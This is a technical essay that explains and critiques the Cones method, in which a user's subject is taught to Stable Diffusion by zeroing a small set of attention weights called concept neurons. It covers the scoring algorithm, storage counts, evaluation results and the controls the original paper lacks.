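# Concept neurons for personalized subjects in text-to-image diffusion models

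## What is a concept neuron in an image generator?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It can draw a cat because its training data contained many captioned pictures of cats, but it cannot draw a particular user's cat, which was not in that data. Since 2022, researchers have published methods for teaching a model a particular subject, such as a pet, a person, a chair or a lake, from a handful of photographs. This task is called personalization or customized generation.

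Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cones* that they could make Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, draw a new subject by setting about one percent of the weights in its attention layers to zero. They called those weights the subject's concept neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to one particular person or thing. The name reflects their hypothesis, posed as a question, that diffusion models may "encode different subjects separately with their neurons."

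### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder can turn a latent back into an image. The diffusion process runs on latents rather than full-size images, mainly because this takes less computation.

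During training the network sees a latent $x$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

where the step number $t$ fixes how much noise goes in. Given $x_t$, $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the caption, the network has to estimate the clean $x$, and training lowers its average squared error. (Many implementations have the network estimate the noise instead, which comes to much the same thing.) To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise and lets the network take a little of it away, then a little more. Liu and colleagues use 50 such steps. At the start there is no picture to go on, so the prompt has a great deal of say in what emerges.

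The prompt gets in through cross-attention layers. Write $c$ for the encoded prompt, a matrix with one row per token (a word or piece of a word), and $f$ for the image features, with one row per location in the picture. A cross-attention layer has three weight matrices, and computes

$$Q = fW_Q, \qquad K = cW_K, \qquad V = cW_V,$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)V,$$

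where $d'$ is the length of a query or key. Each image location has a query, and each token has a key and a value. The product $QK^\top$ scores every location against every token, and the softmax turns the scores at each location into positive shares that add up to one. The location then receives the tokens' values, mixed in those shares. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) describes the resulting attention map as the relevance of each word to each region of the image. Roughly speaking, keys settle where a word acts and values settle what it contributes there.

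The text features $c$ are multiplied by only two of the three matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so these are an obvious place to try changing what a word looks like. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also had an empirical reason to focus on the cross-attention layers, which they report in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*. They trained all the weights of Stable Diffusion on photographs of a moongate (a circular garden gate) and measured how much each layer changed relative to its original size, $\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$. The cross-attention layers changed the most, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Liu and colleagues cite this work when they limit their search to the key and value matrices of the attention layers.

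### Teaching the model one subject

Describing the cat in words may not be enough to make the model draw that particular cat. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce a specific yellow alarm clock from a description. Their prompt specified a retro style, a white face and a yellow number three on the right-hand side, but the model still drew a different clock.

Ruiz and colleagues bound the subject to its own word. The user supplies three to five photographs, all captioned "a V* clock", where V* is the identifier. The identifier has to be a rare token, because the model would have to unlearn the existing meaning of an ordinary English word such as "unique". A random string such as "xxy5syt00" doesn't work well either, because the tokenizer tends to split it into single letters, which have strong associations. The category noun matters just as much, because it lets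 the model use what it has already learned about clocks. When Ruiz and colleagues left the noun out, the similarity between generated and real subjects fell from 0.744 to 0.303 on their preferred measure.

Training then lowers an error with two parts. Liu and colleagues take it over from DreamBooth and call it the concept-implanting loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \mathcal{L}_{sub} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{pr}.$$

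The subject term is the ordinary denoising error, computed on the user's photographs $\mathcal{X}^i$ under the prompt $c^{\mathcal{X}}$ that contains the identifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sub} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\mathcal{X}^i_t, t, c^{\mathcal{X}}) - \mathcal{X}^i \rVert^2\,\right].$$

Here $\hat{x}_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{X}^i_t$ is a photograph with noise added, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. The prior-preserving term $\mathcal{L}_{pr}$ has the same form but uses pictures of other members of the category, with their own captions. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

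Without the second term, a model trained repeatedly on the word "cat" with pictures of one particular cat soon draws every cat as that one. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift. On 15 subjects, they measured how closely generated images of ordinary category members resembled the subject, and adding the term lowered that score from 0.664 to 0.493. It also slightly reduced likeness in images of the subject itself, from 0.712 to 0.684. Ruiz and colleagues generate the other pictures with the untouched model, while Kumari and colleagues retrieve 200 real captioned images.

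Three earlier methods are the standard baselines for Cones, and they differ mainly in what they allow to change.

- Textual Inversion, by Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, learns a single new word embedding for the subject and leaves the whole model frozen.
- DreamBooth trains all the layers of the diffusion model.
- Custom Diffusion, the method of Kumari and colleagues, trains the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers together with the embedding of V*.

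### One weight, and why it goes to zero

In Cones, a neuron is a single parameter. Most research on the inside of neural networks instead uses the word for a unit, which is one output channel of a layer. A unit's value, called its activation, varies with the input, so researchers can record it and see which inputs increase it.

The difference is easy to see in the value matrix. Channel $j$ of the value for token $m$ is a sum,

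$$V_{mj} = \sum_i c_{mi} W_{ij}.$$

The left-hand side is the activation of a unit, and it changes from word to word. A neuron in the Cones sense is one of the weights $W_{ij}$, which stays the same whatever the prompt. It has no activation to measure, so one can only study it by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. A matrix that turns 768 text features into 320 channels has 320 units but 245,760 weights.

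*Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also selects individual entries of the key and value matrices and calls them concept neurons, as Liu and colleagues do. A result about these weights does not automatically apply to units, and it does not settle anything about superposition, the view that concepts are directions spread over many shared units.

In Cones, a weight is a concept neuron for the user's cat if shrinking it towards zero lowers the concept-implanting loss for that cat, which Liu and colleagues test with gradients. They leave out weights that would lower the loss by growing, because a weight can grow without limit but can shrink only to zero. They then "shut" the concept neurons by multiplying the model's weights by a mask that is zero for every concept neuron and one everywhere else. On average, the concept neurons for a single subject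 make up 1.32% of the weights in the attention layers. They report that with those weights at zero, a prompt containing "V* cat" produces the user's cat in whatever scene the rest of the prompt describes.

Deleting these few weights makes the cat appear, although the name "concept neuron" suggests that they store the cat and that deleting them would remove it.

Zeroing weights can be seen as a crude kind of training. DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion change weights to lower a loss, and Cones lowers much the same loss but can only change a weight to zero. In the sum above, setting $W_{ij}$ to zero removes the term $c_{mi}W_{ij}$, and removing enough terms can change the keys and values for V* enough to steer the image towards the cat. The same weights are zeroed for every other word, which is why the loss needs its prior-preserving part. On this reading, a concept neuron is a weight that interfered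 with generating the subject, and it would take a further argument to show that the model stores the subject there.

### The brain cells behind the name

The name "Cones" is a pun on the cone cells of the retina. The term "concept neuron" is a more substantive borrowing from neuroscience. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the 1960s, when Lettvin and Konorski separately proposed that single cells or small groups of cells might represent something as specific as one's grandmother. Evidence came much later, from epilepsy patients who had electrodes placed in the medial temporal lobe (a region that includes the hippocampus) before surgery. One famous cell responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

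Liu and colleagues cite *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), which reports recordings from 2,512 neurons in twelve such patients. After a question such as "Bigger?", the patients compared pairs of pictures from a set of four. To count as a concept neuron, a cell had to respond to exactly one of the four pictures and respond more strongly to questions that named the thing in that picture. Of the 2,512 cells, 128 passed the picture test and 61 passed both, including one that responded to a picture of a tie.

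These cells' responses are also rather stable across contexts. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* used two different stories about the same person or place. Of the cells that had responded to that person or place, 97% showed no effect of the story while the patients were learning it, and 100% showed none during recall.

The analogy with Cones is loose, partly because a weight is not a cell. Bausch and colleagues observed what a cell did when the tie came up, whereas Liu and colleagues change weights and observe what the model draws. The second kind of evidence is in one way stronger, since it is causal. The sign also differs, because the brain cell becomes active for its concept, while the weight has to be removed.

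I think the most serious mismatch between concept neurons in an image generator and concept cells in the brain is familiarity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, note that concept cells tend to respond to things the patient already knows, whereas the user's cat is new to Stable Diffusion.

 There was no memory of that cat in the weights for anyone to find.

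Liu and colleagues also say that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, inspired their method. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that fMRI cannot show concept cells, which researchers needed electrodes to discover. Neighbouring cells in this region usually respond to unrelated things, and fMRI averages over many cells, so it cannot pick out what any one of them responds to.

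Even in the brain, a single concept cell can respond to more than one concept. The Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a cell that fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not for Sylvester Stallone. They take this as a sign of learned association. A recent rival account holds that some of these cells respond to visual resemblance instead. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject it, partly because the study behind it showed each picture only once.

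### Scoring the likeness

Researchers mostly use CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a shared vector space, to measure how closely a generated cat resembles the user's cat. Gal and colleagues introduced the two scores that Liu and colleagues use. Image alignment is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the generated images and those of the user's photographs. Text alignment is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the generated images and that of the prompt without the identifier. For pictures with several subjects, Liu and colleagues average the image alignment scores of the individual subjects.

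Neither score is very informative alone. A model that reproduced the photographs would score very well on image alignment while ignoring the prompt, and one that ignored the subject could still score well on text alignment.

Image alignment has another weakness that matters for claims about individual subjects. Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape. Ruiz and colleagues add that it was not built to distinguish things with similar descriptions, such as two different yellow clocks. They prefer a score based on DINO, an image network whose training favors the distinctive features of a picture. A high image alignment score is therefore decent evidence that the model drew a cat with the right general look, but weaker evidence that it drew this particular cat.

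Small differences in score can still matter. In the comparison by Ruiz and colleagues on Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scored 0.803 on image alignment and Textual Inversion scored 0.780, yet people judged DreamBooth the better likeness 68% of the time and Textual Inversion 22%. Scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within one paper, on the same prompts and subjects, because absolute values differ between papers. For text alignment with a single subject, Textual Inversion scores 0.255 in Ruiz and colleagues, 0.312 in Liu and colleagues, and 72.69 in Liao and colleagues, who evidently use another scale.

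## How does Cones find the neurons of a subject?

Liu and colleagues want to find a small set of weights in Stable Diffusion such that deleting those alone makes the model draw the user's cat. They can't test every set, because $n$ weights have $2^n$ subsets and $n$ is in the tens of millions. Even deleting the weights one at a time, and measuring the loss after each deletion, would take tens of millions of runs of the network.

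Cones avoids this by using gradients. A single backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Cones can then use a weight's slope and current value to estimate how shrinking that weight would change the loss.

### The test for one weight

Write $\theta$ for one weight and $L$ for the concept-implanting loss, and hold all the other weights fixed. Now shrink $\theta$ by a small fraction $\delta$, so that it becomes $(1-\delta)\theta$. To first order,

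$$L\big((1-\delta)\theta\big) \approx L(\theta) - \delta\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

So moving the weight toward zero lowers the loss if the product $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive, which happens when the weight and the slope have the same sign. This product is the weight's score. If the score is negative, moving the weight away from zero would lower the loss, and Cones leaves the weight alone.

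Liu and colleagues derive the same criterion in a slightly different form. They shrink each weight by an amount proportional to its score, $\delta = \rho\,\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ with a small constant $\rho$, and the loss then falls by about $\rho\,(\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta)^2$. This gives their theorem that the decrease is proportional to the square of the score. The square appears only because the step is proportional to the score. If every weight shrank by the same percentage, the decrease would be proportional to the score itself.

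Setting $\delta = 1$ in the formula corresponds to deleting the weight, and gives an estimate that the loss will drop by exactly the score. Cones in effect ends up using the score this way, although the derivation only covers small $\delta$. The estimate may still be decent for one weight among millions, since setting a single weight to zero hardly changes the network. It is much less reliable for deleting hundreds of thousands of weights together.

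### The threshold decides the size of the set

According to the theorem, a weight is a concept neuron if and only if its score is positive. Taken literally, this criterion should select roughly half of the weights, rather than one in a hundred. Hardly any weight in a large network has a slope of exactly zero, so nearly every weight has a positive or negative score. There is no obvious reason for one sign to be much more common than the other for photographs of a cat that the model never saw in training.

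Cones keeps only the weights whose score, summed over several measurements, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The set is tiny when $\tau$ is high and grows towards that half as $\tau$ falls to zero.

Liu and colleagues do not report what value of $\tau$ they used or how they chose it. A value would not transfer easily anyway, because the scores scale with the loss and also change with $\lambda$, the weight on the prior-preserving term. The figure of about one percent therefore depends partly on the method's settings. It would be a stronger finding about the model if likeness to the subject rose steeply with the number of neurons selected and then levelled off, but the paper does not plot likeness against $\tau$.

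### A toy example with two weights

A loss with only two weights is enough to show what can go wrong between the local test and the deletion. Take

$$L = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 0.5)^2, \qquad \theta = (0.8,\ 0.5).$$

The weights add up to 1.3 and should add up to 0.5, so the loss is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The slope of the loss is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ for both weights. The scores are $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$ for $\theta_1$ and $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$ for $\theta_2$. Both are positive, so both weights are concept neurons by the theorem.

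| Threshold | Weights set to zero | Drop that the scores predict | Actual drop | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | $\theta_1$ | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ | 2.08 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

With $\tau = 1$ the result is perfect. With $\tau = 0.5$ Cones also deletes $\theta_2$, so the sum falls to zero and the loss is 0.25. Shrinking $\theta_2$ a little would have reduced the loss at the start, but once $\theta_1$ is deleted there is no error left to correct.

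The predicted drops are also far too large. The scores predict a drop of 2.08, but the loss was only 0.64 to begin with. Each score assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero and that the other weight doesn't change, and neither assumption holds in this example. A positive score means that the loss falls when the weight first starts to shrink, but the loss may still rise if the weight is deleted entirely, especially if many weights are deleted at once.

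### Algorithm 1

Liu and colleagues use more than the slope at the starting point. The method they describe as naive is to measure the score at several values of the weight between its present value and zero, and add up the results. Their Algorithm 1 does something similar for all weights in parallel. Here $\theta$ stands for the whole list of weights, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry.

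1. Start from the pretrained weights, $\theta^1 = \theta$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current weights $\theta^k$, and from it every weight's score, $\theta^k \odot \nabla L(\theta^k)$.
3. Move each weight by a small amount that depends on its score: $\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k \odot \big(1 - \rho\,\theta^k \odot \nabla L(\theta^k)\big)$.
4. Repeat for $K$ measurements and add up the scores of each weight. Call the list of sums $M_p$.
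5. Output a mask $M$ that is 0 wherever $M_p > \tau$ and 1 everywhere else.

Finally, Cones multiplies the original weights by the mask. It uses the intermediate values $\theta^2, \theta^3, \dots$ only to collect scores, then discards them.

Step 3 adapts the spacing of the measurements to the loss. A weight changes quickly where its score is large and slowly where its score is close to zero, so many of the measurements have scores near zero and add little to the sum. Liu and colleagues argue that weights with long stretches of these ambiguous scores will therefore tend to miss the threshold, which makes the selection more cautious.

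However, step 3 is a form of gradient descent, which slows to a halt as it approaches a minimum of the loss. Suppose there is only one weight, with $L = (\theta - 0.9)^2$ and $\theta = 1$. Shrinking the weight by a tenth would reduce the loss from 0.01 to 0, but deleting it would raise the loss to 0.81.

The naive method keeps the weight, because the scores at $\theta$ = 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 are 0.2, −0.225, −0.4, −0.325 and 0, which sum to −0.75. Under Algorithm 1 with a small $\rho$, the weight shrinks gradually from 1 towards 0.9 and stops there. It never goes below 0.9, where shrinking does harm, so all its scores are positive and the algorithm deletes it if $\tau$ is low enough.

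A single weight in Stable Diffusion is probably too small to overshoot like this by itself. But a large group of weights that push the output in the same direction can behave just like the one weight here. Shrinking them all by a tenth would help, but the mask can only delete them or leave them unchanged.

### The version that Liu and colleagues ran

In practice, Cones uses a faster variant, Algorithm A2 in its appendix. It attaches a multiplier $\xi$ to every weight, so the network uses $\xi \odot \theta$ instead of $\theta$. All multipliers start at 1, so the network is initially unchanged. The pretrained weights stay frozen, and gradient descent trains the multipliers to lower the concept-implanting loss.

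By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one multiplier is

$$\frac{\partial L(\xi\theta)}{\partial \xi} = \theta \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial(\xi\theta)},$$

and at $\xi = 1$ this is the score. Each training step thus lowers a multiplier by about $\rho$ times the current score, where $\rho$ is now the learning rate. After $K$ steps,

$$\xi \approx 1 - \rho \times (\text{sum of the scores}) = 1 - \rho M_p.$$

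The multiplier is itself a running total, so Cones doesn't need to keep a separate one. The condition $M_p > \tau$ becomes $\xi < 1 - \rho\tau$, and Cones sets to zero every weight whose multiplier has fallen below that cut-off.

In the toy example, one step with $\rho = 0.1$ takes the multipliers from (1, 1) to (0.872, 0.92). With $\tau = 1$, the cut-off is 0.9, and only the multiplier of $\theta_1$ is below it. With $\tau = 0.5$, the cut-off is 0.95, and both multipliers are below it. This is the same outcome as before.

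If training on the toy loss continues until it converges, the multipliers settle at about 0.28 and 0.55, where the loss is zero and both weights are reduced but neither is deleted. Thresholding then turns the multipliers into a mask by rounding each one to zero or one. A cut-off between 0.28 and 0.55 deletes $\theta_1$, restores $\theta_2$ to its full value and happens to keep the loss at zero, while any cut-off above 0.55 deletes both weights and raises the loss to 0.25. Rounding also lowers any multiplier above 1 back to 1, even though its rise was helping to lower the loss.

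The rounding appears to be drastic for Stable Diffusion. Liu and colleagues train for 1,000 steps on one graphics processor with a batch size of 2. They scale a base learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for a single subject by the batch size, so the effective rate should be $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The rate adds up to 0.04 over 1,000 steps, so with plain gradient descent a multiplier ends at 1 minus 0.04 times its average score. It would need an average score of about 25 to get near zero. A score that high is not believable for one weight out of millions, because a score is roughly the drop in loss from deleting that weight.

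The paper does not name the optimizer. Adam is a reasonable guess, since the training script that Hugging Face's *Custom Diffusion* describes for the related method of Kumari and colleagues uses Adam's settings. If the optimizer is Adam, a multiplier could fall by about 0.04 at most, because Adam rescales each gradient so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. The final multiplier would also depend more on how consistently the gradient kept the same sign than on its size, and $M_p$ would no longer be a sum of scores.

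Either way, a typical concept neuron has probably lost no more than about 4% of its value during the search before Cones sets it to zero. The derivation in the appendix requires changes about this small, because its argument that Algorithm A2 gives the same answer as Algorithm 1 assumes that the multipliers stay close to their starting value of 1. The evidence from the search therefore comes from multipliers near 1, although Cones uses the result to set them to 0.

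Neither algorithm measures the loss again after the deletion, so whether setting the neurons straight to zero helps has to be judged from the generated pictures.

### Is this training?

Liu and colleagues present it as an advantage that Cones doesn't have to optimize the concept neurons further once it has located them. It doesn't have to learn new values for the weights, since deleted weights are set to zero and all others keep their pretrained values. But locating the neurons itself requires training. Liu and colleagues mention "a few gradient computations" in the introduction, and the setup in their appendix has 1,000 training steps.

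The same appendix gives the settings for the rival methods, which allows a rough comparison. Cones processes 2,000 training examples for one subject (steps multiplied by batch size), compared with 2,400 for Custom Diffusion and 800 for DreamBooth. Its search is also similar to Custom Diffusion's, because while Algorithm A2 runs, it adjusts one number for every weight it considers, just as Custom Diffusion adjusts the weight itself.

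Custom Diffusion keeps the trained numbers at full precision, whereas Cones keeps only one bit per weight, which records whether the weight is deleted. The result takes much less storage, and it is scientifically interesting because it is surprising that such a coarse change could be enough. The information about the cat comes from the photographs, through a thousand gradient steps that determine which bits to flip. The mask is therefore learned, like the masks that researchers have trained over frozen weights in other networks.

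Besides shrinking the weights, the repetition probably makes their ranking more reliable. The loss is an average over photographs, noise levels and random noise, but each step samples only a couple of these combinations, so a score from one step is a noisy estimate. Averaging over 1,000 steps gives a much steadier ranking than a single backward pass could. This matters because noise could otherwise determine which of the millions of weights rank in the top one percent.

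### Which weights does the search cover?

Liu and colleagues write that they search only the "K-V attention layers". In this they follow Kumari and colleagues, whose method trains key and value matrices only in the cross-attention layers, which take in the text.

Stable Diffusion also has self-attention layers, where the keys and values come from the image features instead of the prompt, so each location in the picture can draw on the others. Each self-attention layer is paired with a cross-attention layer. In *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated version of the code that keeps the original names, the self-attention layer is called `attn1` and the cross-attention layer that follows it is called `attn2`. Both have matrices named `to_k` and `to_v`.

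Diffusers, a widely used library for running such models, has the same arrangement. In the source code hosted by Hugging Face, `attn1` receives no text unless the user turns on an option for it, while `attn2` always receives the encoded prompt. The library's training script for Custom Diffusion trains the key and value weights of `attn2` and freezes those of `attn1`.

To show how little the concept neurons of a cat and a wooden pot overlap, Cones plots them for a single layer whose name ends in `attn1.to_v`. In the Diffusers naming convention, this is the value matrix of a self-attention layer, which Custom Diffusion would not have updated.

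The simplest explanation is that the search covered the keys and values of both self-attention and cross-attention. The paper's definition of sparsity fits this, since it gives concept neurons as a percentage of all the neurons "of the attention layers" without mentioning cross-attention specifically. Alternatively, the label in the figure may be a mistake, and the search did follow Custom Diffusion. The paper's text doesn't show which is true. Unless the label is wrong, at least some of the published concept neurons are in self-attention.

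The effect of deleting a weight depends on whether it is in a cross-attention or a self-attention layer. In cross-attention, the deletion changes what the words of the prompt contribute, including V*. In self-attention, it changes how parts of the image influence each other. This can still affect V* differently from other words, because the image features already contain information from the prompt, carried over from earlier layers and denoising steps. But this effect is indirect, and the argument that text enters through the key and value matrices doesn't justify looking for concept neurons in self-attention layers.

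### How many weights is one percent?

The layout of the denoising network determines the number of cross-attention weights. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image features in stages and then enlarges them again. A configuration file on Hugging Face that lists Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its source gives 768 text features per token and layer widths of 320, 640 and 1,280 channels. The Hugging Face file for version 1.2 has the same figures and lists the blocks in full.

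There are 16 cross-attention layers. On the way down the network has two at each width, there is one more with 1,280 channels in the middle, and on the way up it has three at each width. That makes five layers with 320 channels, five with 640 and six with 1,280. Each layer has a key matrix and a value matrix of size 768 × width, so the total is

$$2 \times 768 \times (5 \times 320 + 5 \times 640 + 6 \times 1280) = 19{,}169{,}280.$$

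The count of 19.2 million roughly matches the storage that Kumari and colleagues report. Their method stores 75 MB for each subject, and 19.2 million numbers at four bytes each take up about 77 MB. That is around 2% of the parameters in the whole U-Net, which has 859,520,964 according to Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet*, a page on version 1.5, which has the same layer widths.

If the search covers only these matrices, the average of 1.32% comes to about 253,000 weights per subject. Including self-attention would raise this figure considerably, because its square key and value matrices hold another 24.8 million weights.

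| Key and value weights searched | Number | 1.32% of them | Index file at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention only | 19.2 million | 253,000 | 1.0 MB |
| Self-attention only | 24.8 million | 327,000 | 1.3 MB |
| Both | 44.0 million | 580,000 | 2.3 MB |

The last column may help tell these readings apart, since Cones stores a subject as a list of the positions of its concept neurons. The average file for one subject is 1.43 MB, with a spread of 0.34 MB between subjects. That is closest to self-attention only, the only reading that the text does not suggest. It is rather large for cross-attention only and much too small for both, unless the files are compressed or use fewer than four bytes per position. Liu and colleagues say only that the entries are integers, so the file size is weak evidence. A subject's set could contain from about 250,000 to more than 500,000 weights.

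## Does setting these weights to zero produce the subject?

Judging by the generated pictures, Stable Diffusion with roughly one percent of its attention weights set to zero draws a user's subject about as well as it does after ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues posted these results, all from Stable Diffusion 1.4, in March 2023. They expected the method to carry over easily to other image generators, such as Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but they report no tests on those.

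### The attention maps

One figure compares the model's attention maps, which show where in the picture each word acts, before and after the concept neurons are set to zero. Afterward, the outline of the subject appears in the map for V*, and the subject appears in the generated picture.

So the identifier now acts on the part of the picture that contains the subject. But any method that ties V* to a subject should have this effect, and Liu and colleagues do not show the same maps for DreamBooth or Custom Diffusion.

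The maps also can't show which of the deleted weights matter. A layer's map depends on its queries and keys but not on its values, so deleting a weight in a value matrix can only affect the maps in later layers and later denoising steps, through the image features. By then the features may already contain the beginnings of the user's cat, so the outline at V* could partly result from drawing the cat rather than cause it.

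### Scores and votes for one subject

For the alignment scores, Liu and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts per subject. They don't mention discarding any. In their user study, people saw pictures from all four methods and picked the one that best matched the prompt, or the one most similar to the reference photographs.

| Method | Text alignment | Image alignment | Votes for matching the prompt | Votes for likeness |
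|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.312 | 0.744 | 18.83% | 26.17% |
| DreamBooth | 0.344 | 0.731 | 26.17% | 28.00% |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.352 | 0.722 | 26.83% | 20.67% |
| Cones | 0.361 | 0.725 | 28.17% | 25.17% |

Cones has the highest text alignment and the third-highest image alignment, just ahead of Custom Diffusion. Liu and colleagues suggest that overfitting raises image alignment scores. That would be consistent with Textual Inversion having the highest image alignment and the lowest text alignment.

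It is surprising that Cones, which can only delete weights, gets within 0.02 of the best image score.

However, the table has no row for the original model. Given the prompt "a cat", Stable Diffusion would draw some other cat, and because CLIP is poor at telling similar things apart, that cat could also have a fairly high image alignment with the photographs. Without the original model's score, we can't tell how much of the 0.725 comes from drawing this particular cat.

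The high text alignment is ambiguous for a similar reason. The original model, which has not learned the subject, might even score higher on it than all four methods. Cones may follow prompts well because it captures the subject cleanly, as Liu and colleagues interpret the result, or because setting weights to zero changes the model less than the other methods do.

The votes are close too. The single-subject part of the study had three subjects with four prompts each, and 50 people answered each question. That makes 600 votes on prompt match and 600 on likeness, and the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 600. On prompt match, Cones got 169 votes and Custom Diffusion got 161. A gap of eight votes could easily be chance, especially since all 600 votes concern the same twelve sets of pictures. On likeness, Cones got 151 votes, close to the 150 expected if people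 had picked at random.

### The best two of fifty

Liu and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with each method and showed study participants only the best two, so the participants did not see typical images. For the paper's visual comparisons, the researchers picked the best two of 20. They don't say who picked the images or by what standard. In the single-subject example, a plush tortoise, they judged Cones about as good as DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion for likeness, and better at following the prompt.

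They treated all four methods in the same way, so the selection doesn't obviously favor Cones. But it makes it impossible to see how often each method succeeds. Suppose a method draws a good likeness only once in ten attempts. The chance of getting at least two good pictures from $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^n - n \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{\,n-1},$$

which is 61% for 20 attempts and 97% for 50. A method that almost always succeeds would look hardly any better in the user study than one that fails nine times out of ten.

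*Cones 2* (2023), a follow-up by much the same group, gives a better idea of the success rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reran the original Cones on a later model, Stable Diffusion 2.1-base. They used five random seeds per prompt, and their count of 80 images per method for each task implies that they kept every image. They also asked whether the picture contained the customized subject, which is a better question than which of several pictures was best. For single subjects, 69.60% of the answers were positive for Cones, compared with 71.50% for DreamBooth and 67.60% for Custom Diffusion.

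Cones seems to produce a recognizable subject in about two out of three pictures, which is no worse than methods that train the weights freely. On the same model, it scored 0.331 for text alignment and 0.722 for image alignment, again close to the other methods' scores. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4, although an independent test would be stronger evidence.

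### Do the exact values matter?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether zero is a good value for the concept neurons, or merely a convenient one. They kept the same set of weights for a subject, froze the rest of the model, and trained new values for the set by lowering the concept-implanting loss. They did this at several levels of precision:

- ordinary 32-bit numbers (float32)
- 16-bit numbers (float16)
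- four possible values per weight, which they call quaternary
- two possible values, which amounts to setting the weights to zero without further training.

They report similar results at every level and take this as evidence that concept neurons are robust. If they are right, the choice of weights matters much more than the weights' values. This would be a substantial finding, because the search itself probably changes a typical concept neuron by only a few percent, so setting it to zero could easily have been too large a change.

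The evidence is one figure of example pictures, with no alignment scores or votes. If training works, trained values should lower the loss at least as well as zeros do, because training could choose zero. If the pictures look equally good, either zeroing is already about as good as this set of weights allows, or the differences are too small to see in a few examples. Alignment scores for each level of precision would have helped show which is true.

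The experiment also uses only one set of weights. Training almost any set of a few hundred thousand weights at full precision may be enough to teach the model to generate a particular cat. Showing that the selected weights are special would require training an equally large random set in the same way and getting clearly worse pictures.

### One percent of the weights, two percent of the storage

A single subject's set contains 1.32% ± 0.29% of the attention weights, and storing their positions takes 1.43 MB. Liu and colleagues report 72 MB for Custom Diffusion and 3.3 GB for DreamBooth, so Cones uses about 2% as much space as Custom Diffusion and 0.04% as much as DreamBooth. Their headline figure is a smaller saving, about 90% over earlier methods, which roughly matches the four-subject case, where the list of positions grows to 7.75 MB.

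The small file is a practical advantage, but it can still hold a good deal of information about a cat. Even with ideal compression, specifying which 1.32% of the 19.2 million cross-attention weights to delete takes about 240 kilobytes, or more than twice that if the search also covered self-attention.

A small file also isn't evidence that the model has neurons for the subject. *Cones 2* represents a subject with a single vector, added to the embedding of the category word, instead of concept neurons. The vector takes up 4.8 KB, about 1/300 the size of the list of positions. This method leaves every weight of the image network unchanged, yet on Stable Diffusion 2.1-base it scored 0.330 for text alignment and 0.725 for image alignment, practically the same as Cones.

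### The missing controls

In their March 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues report no control in which they set an equal number of randomly chosen weights to zero. Random deletion would be very unlikely to produce the user's cat, since the choice of weights would not depend on the cat. But the control would show how deleting one percent of the weights affects the pictures and scores in general, and so how much of the change is due to the selection.

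A random sample of weights would be a fairer control if it matched the selected weights in layer and size. The search may select more large weights, which tend to have larger scores, and more weights from some layers than others. Zeroing a random sample could have less effect simply because its weights are smaller.

Another subject's mask would be a still better control. Applying the wooden pot's mask and asking for "a V* cat" would change almost nothing about the procedure except the photographs used to derive the mask. If the user's cat appeared only with its own mask, that would be good evidence that the mask is specific to the cat.

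Liao and colleagues ran a control with random weights in 2025, but it tested their own method, which trains the selected weights instead of setting them to zero.

Liu and colleagues also report no numerical test of how the mask affects unrelated prompts. Setting the weights to zero affects every prompt, but the loss has no term that preserves the model's output for other subjects, such as lighthouses, while the model is learning a cat.

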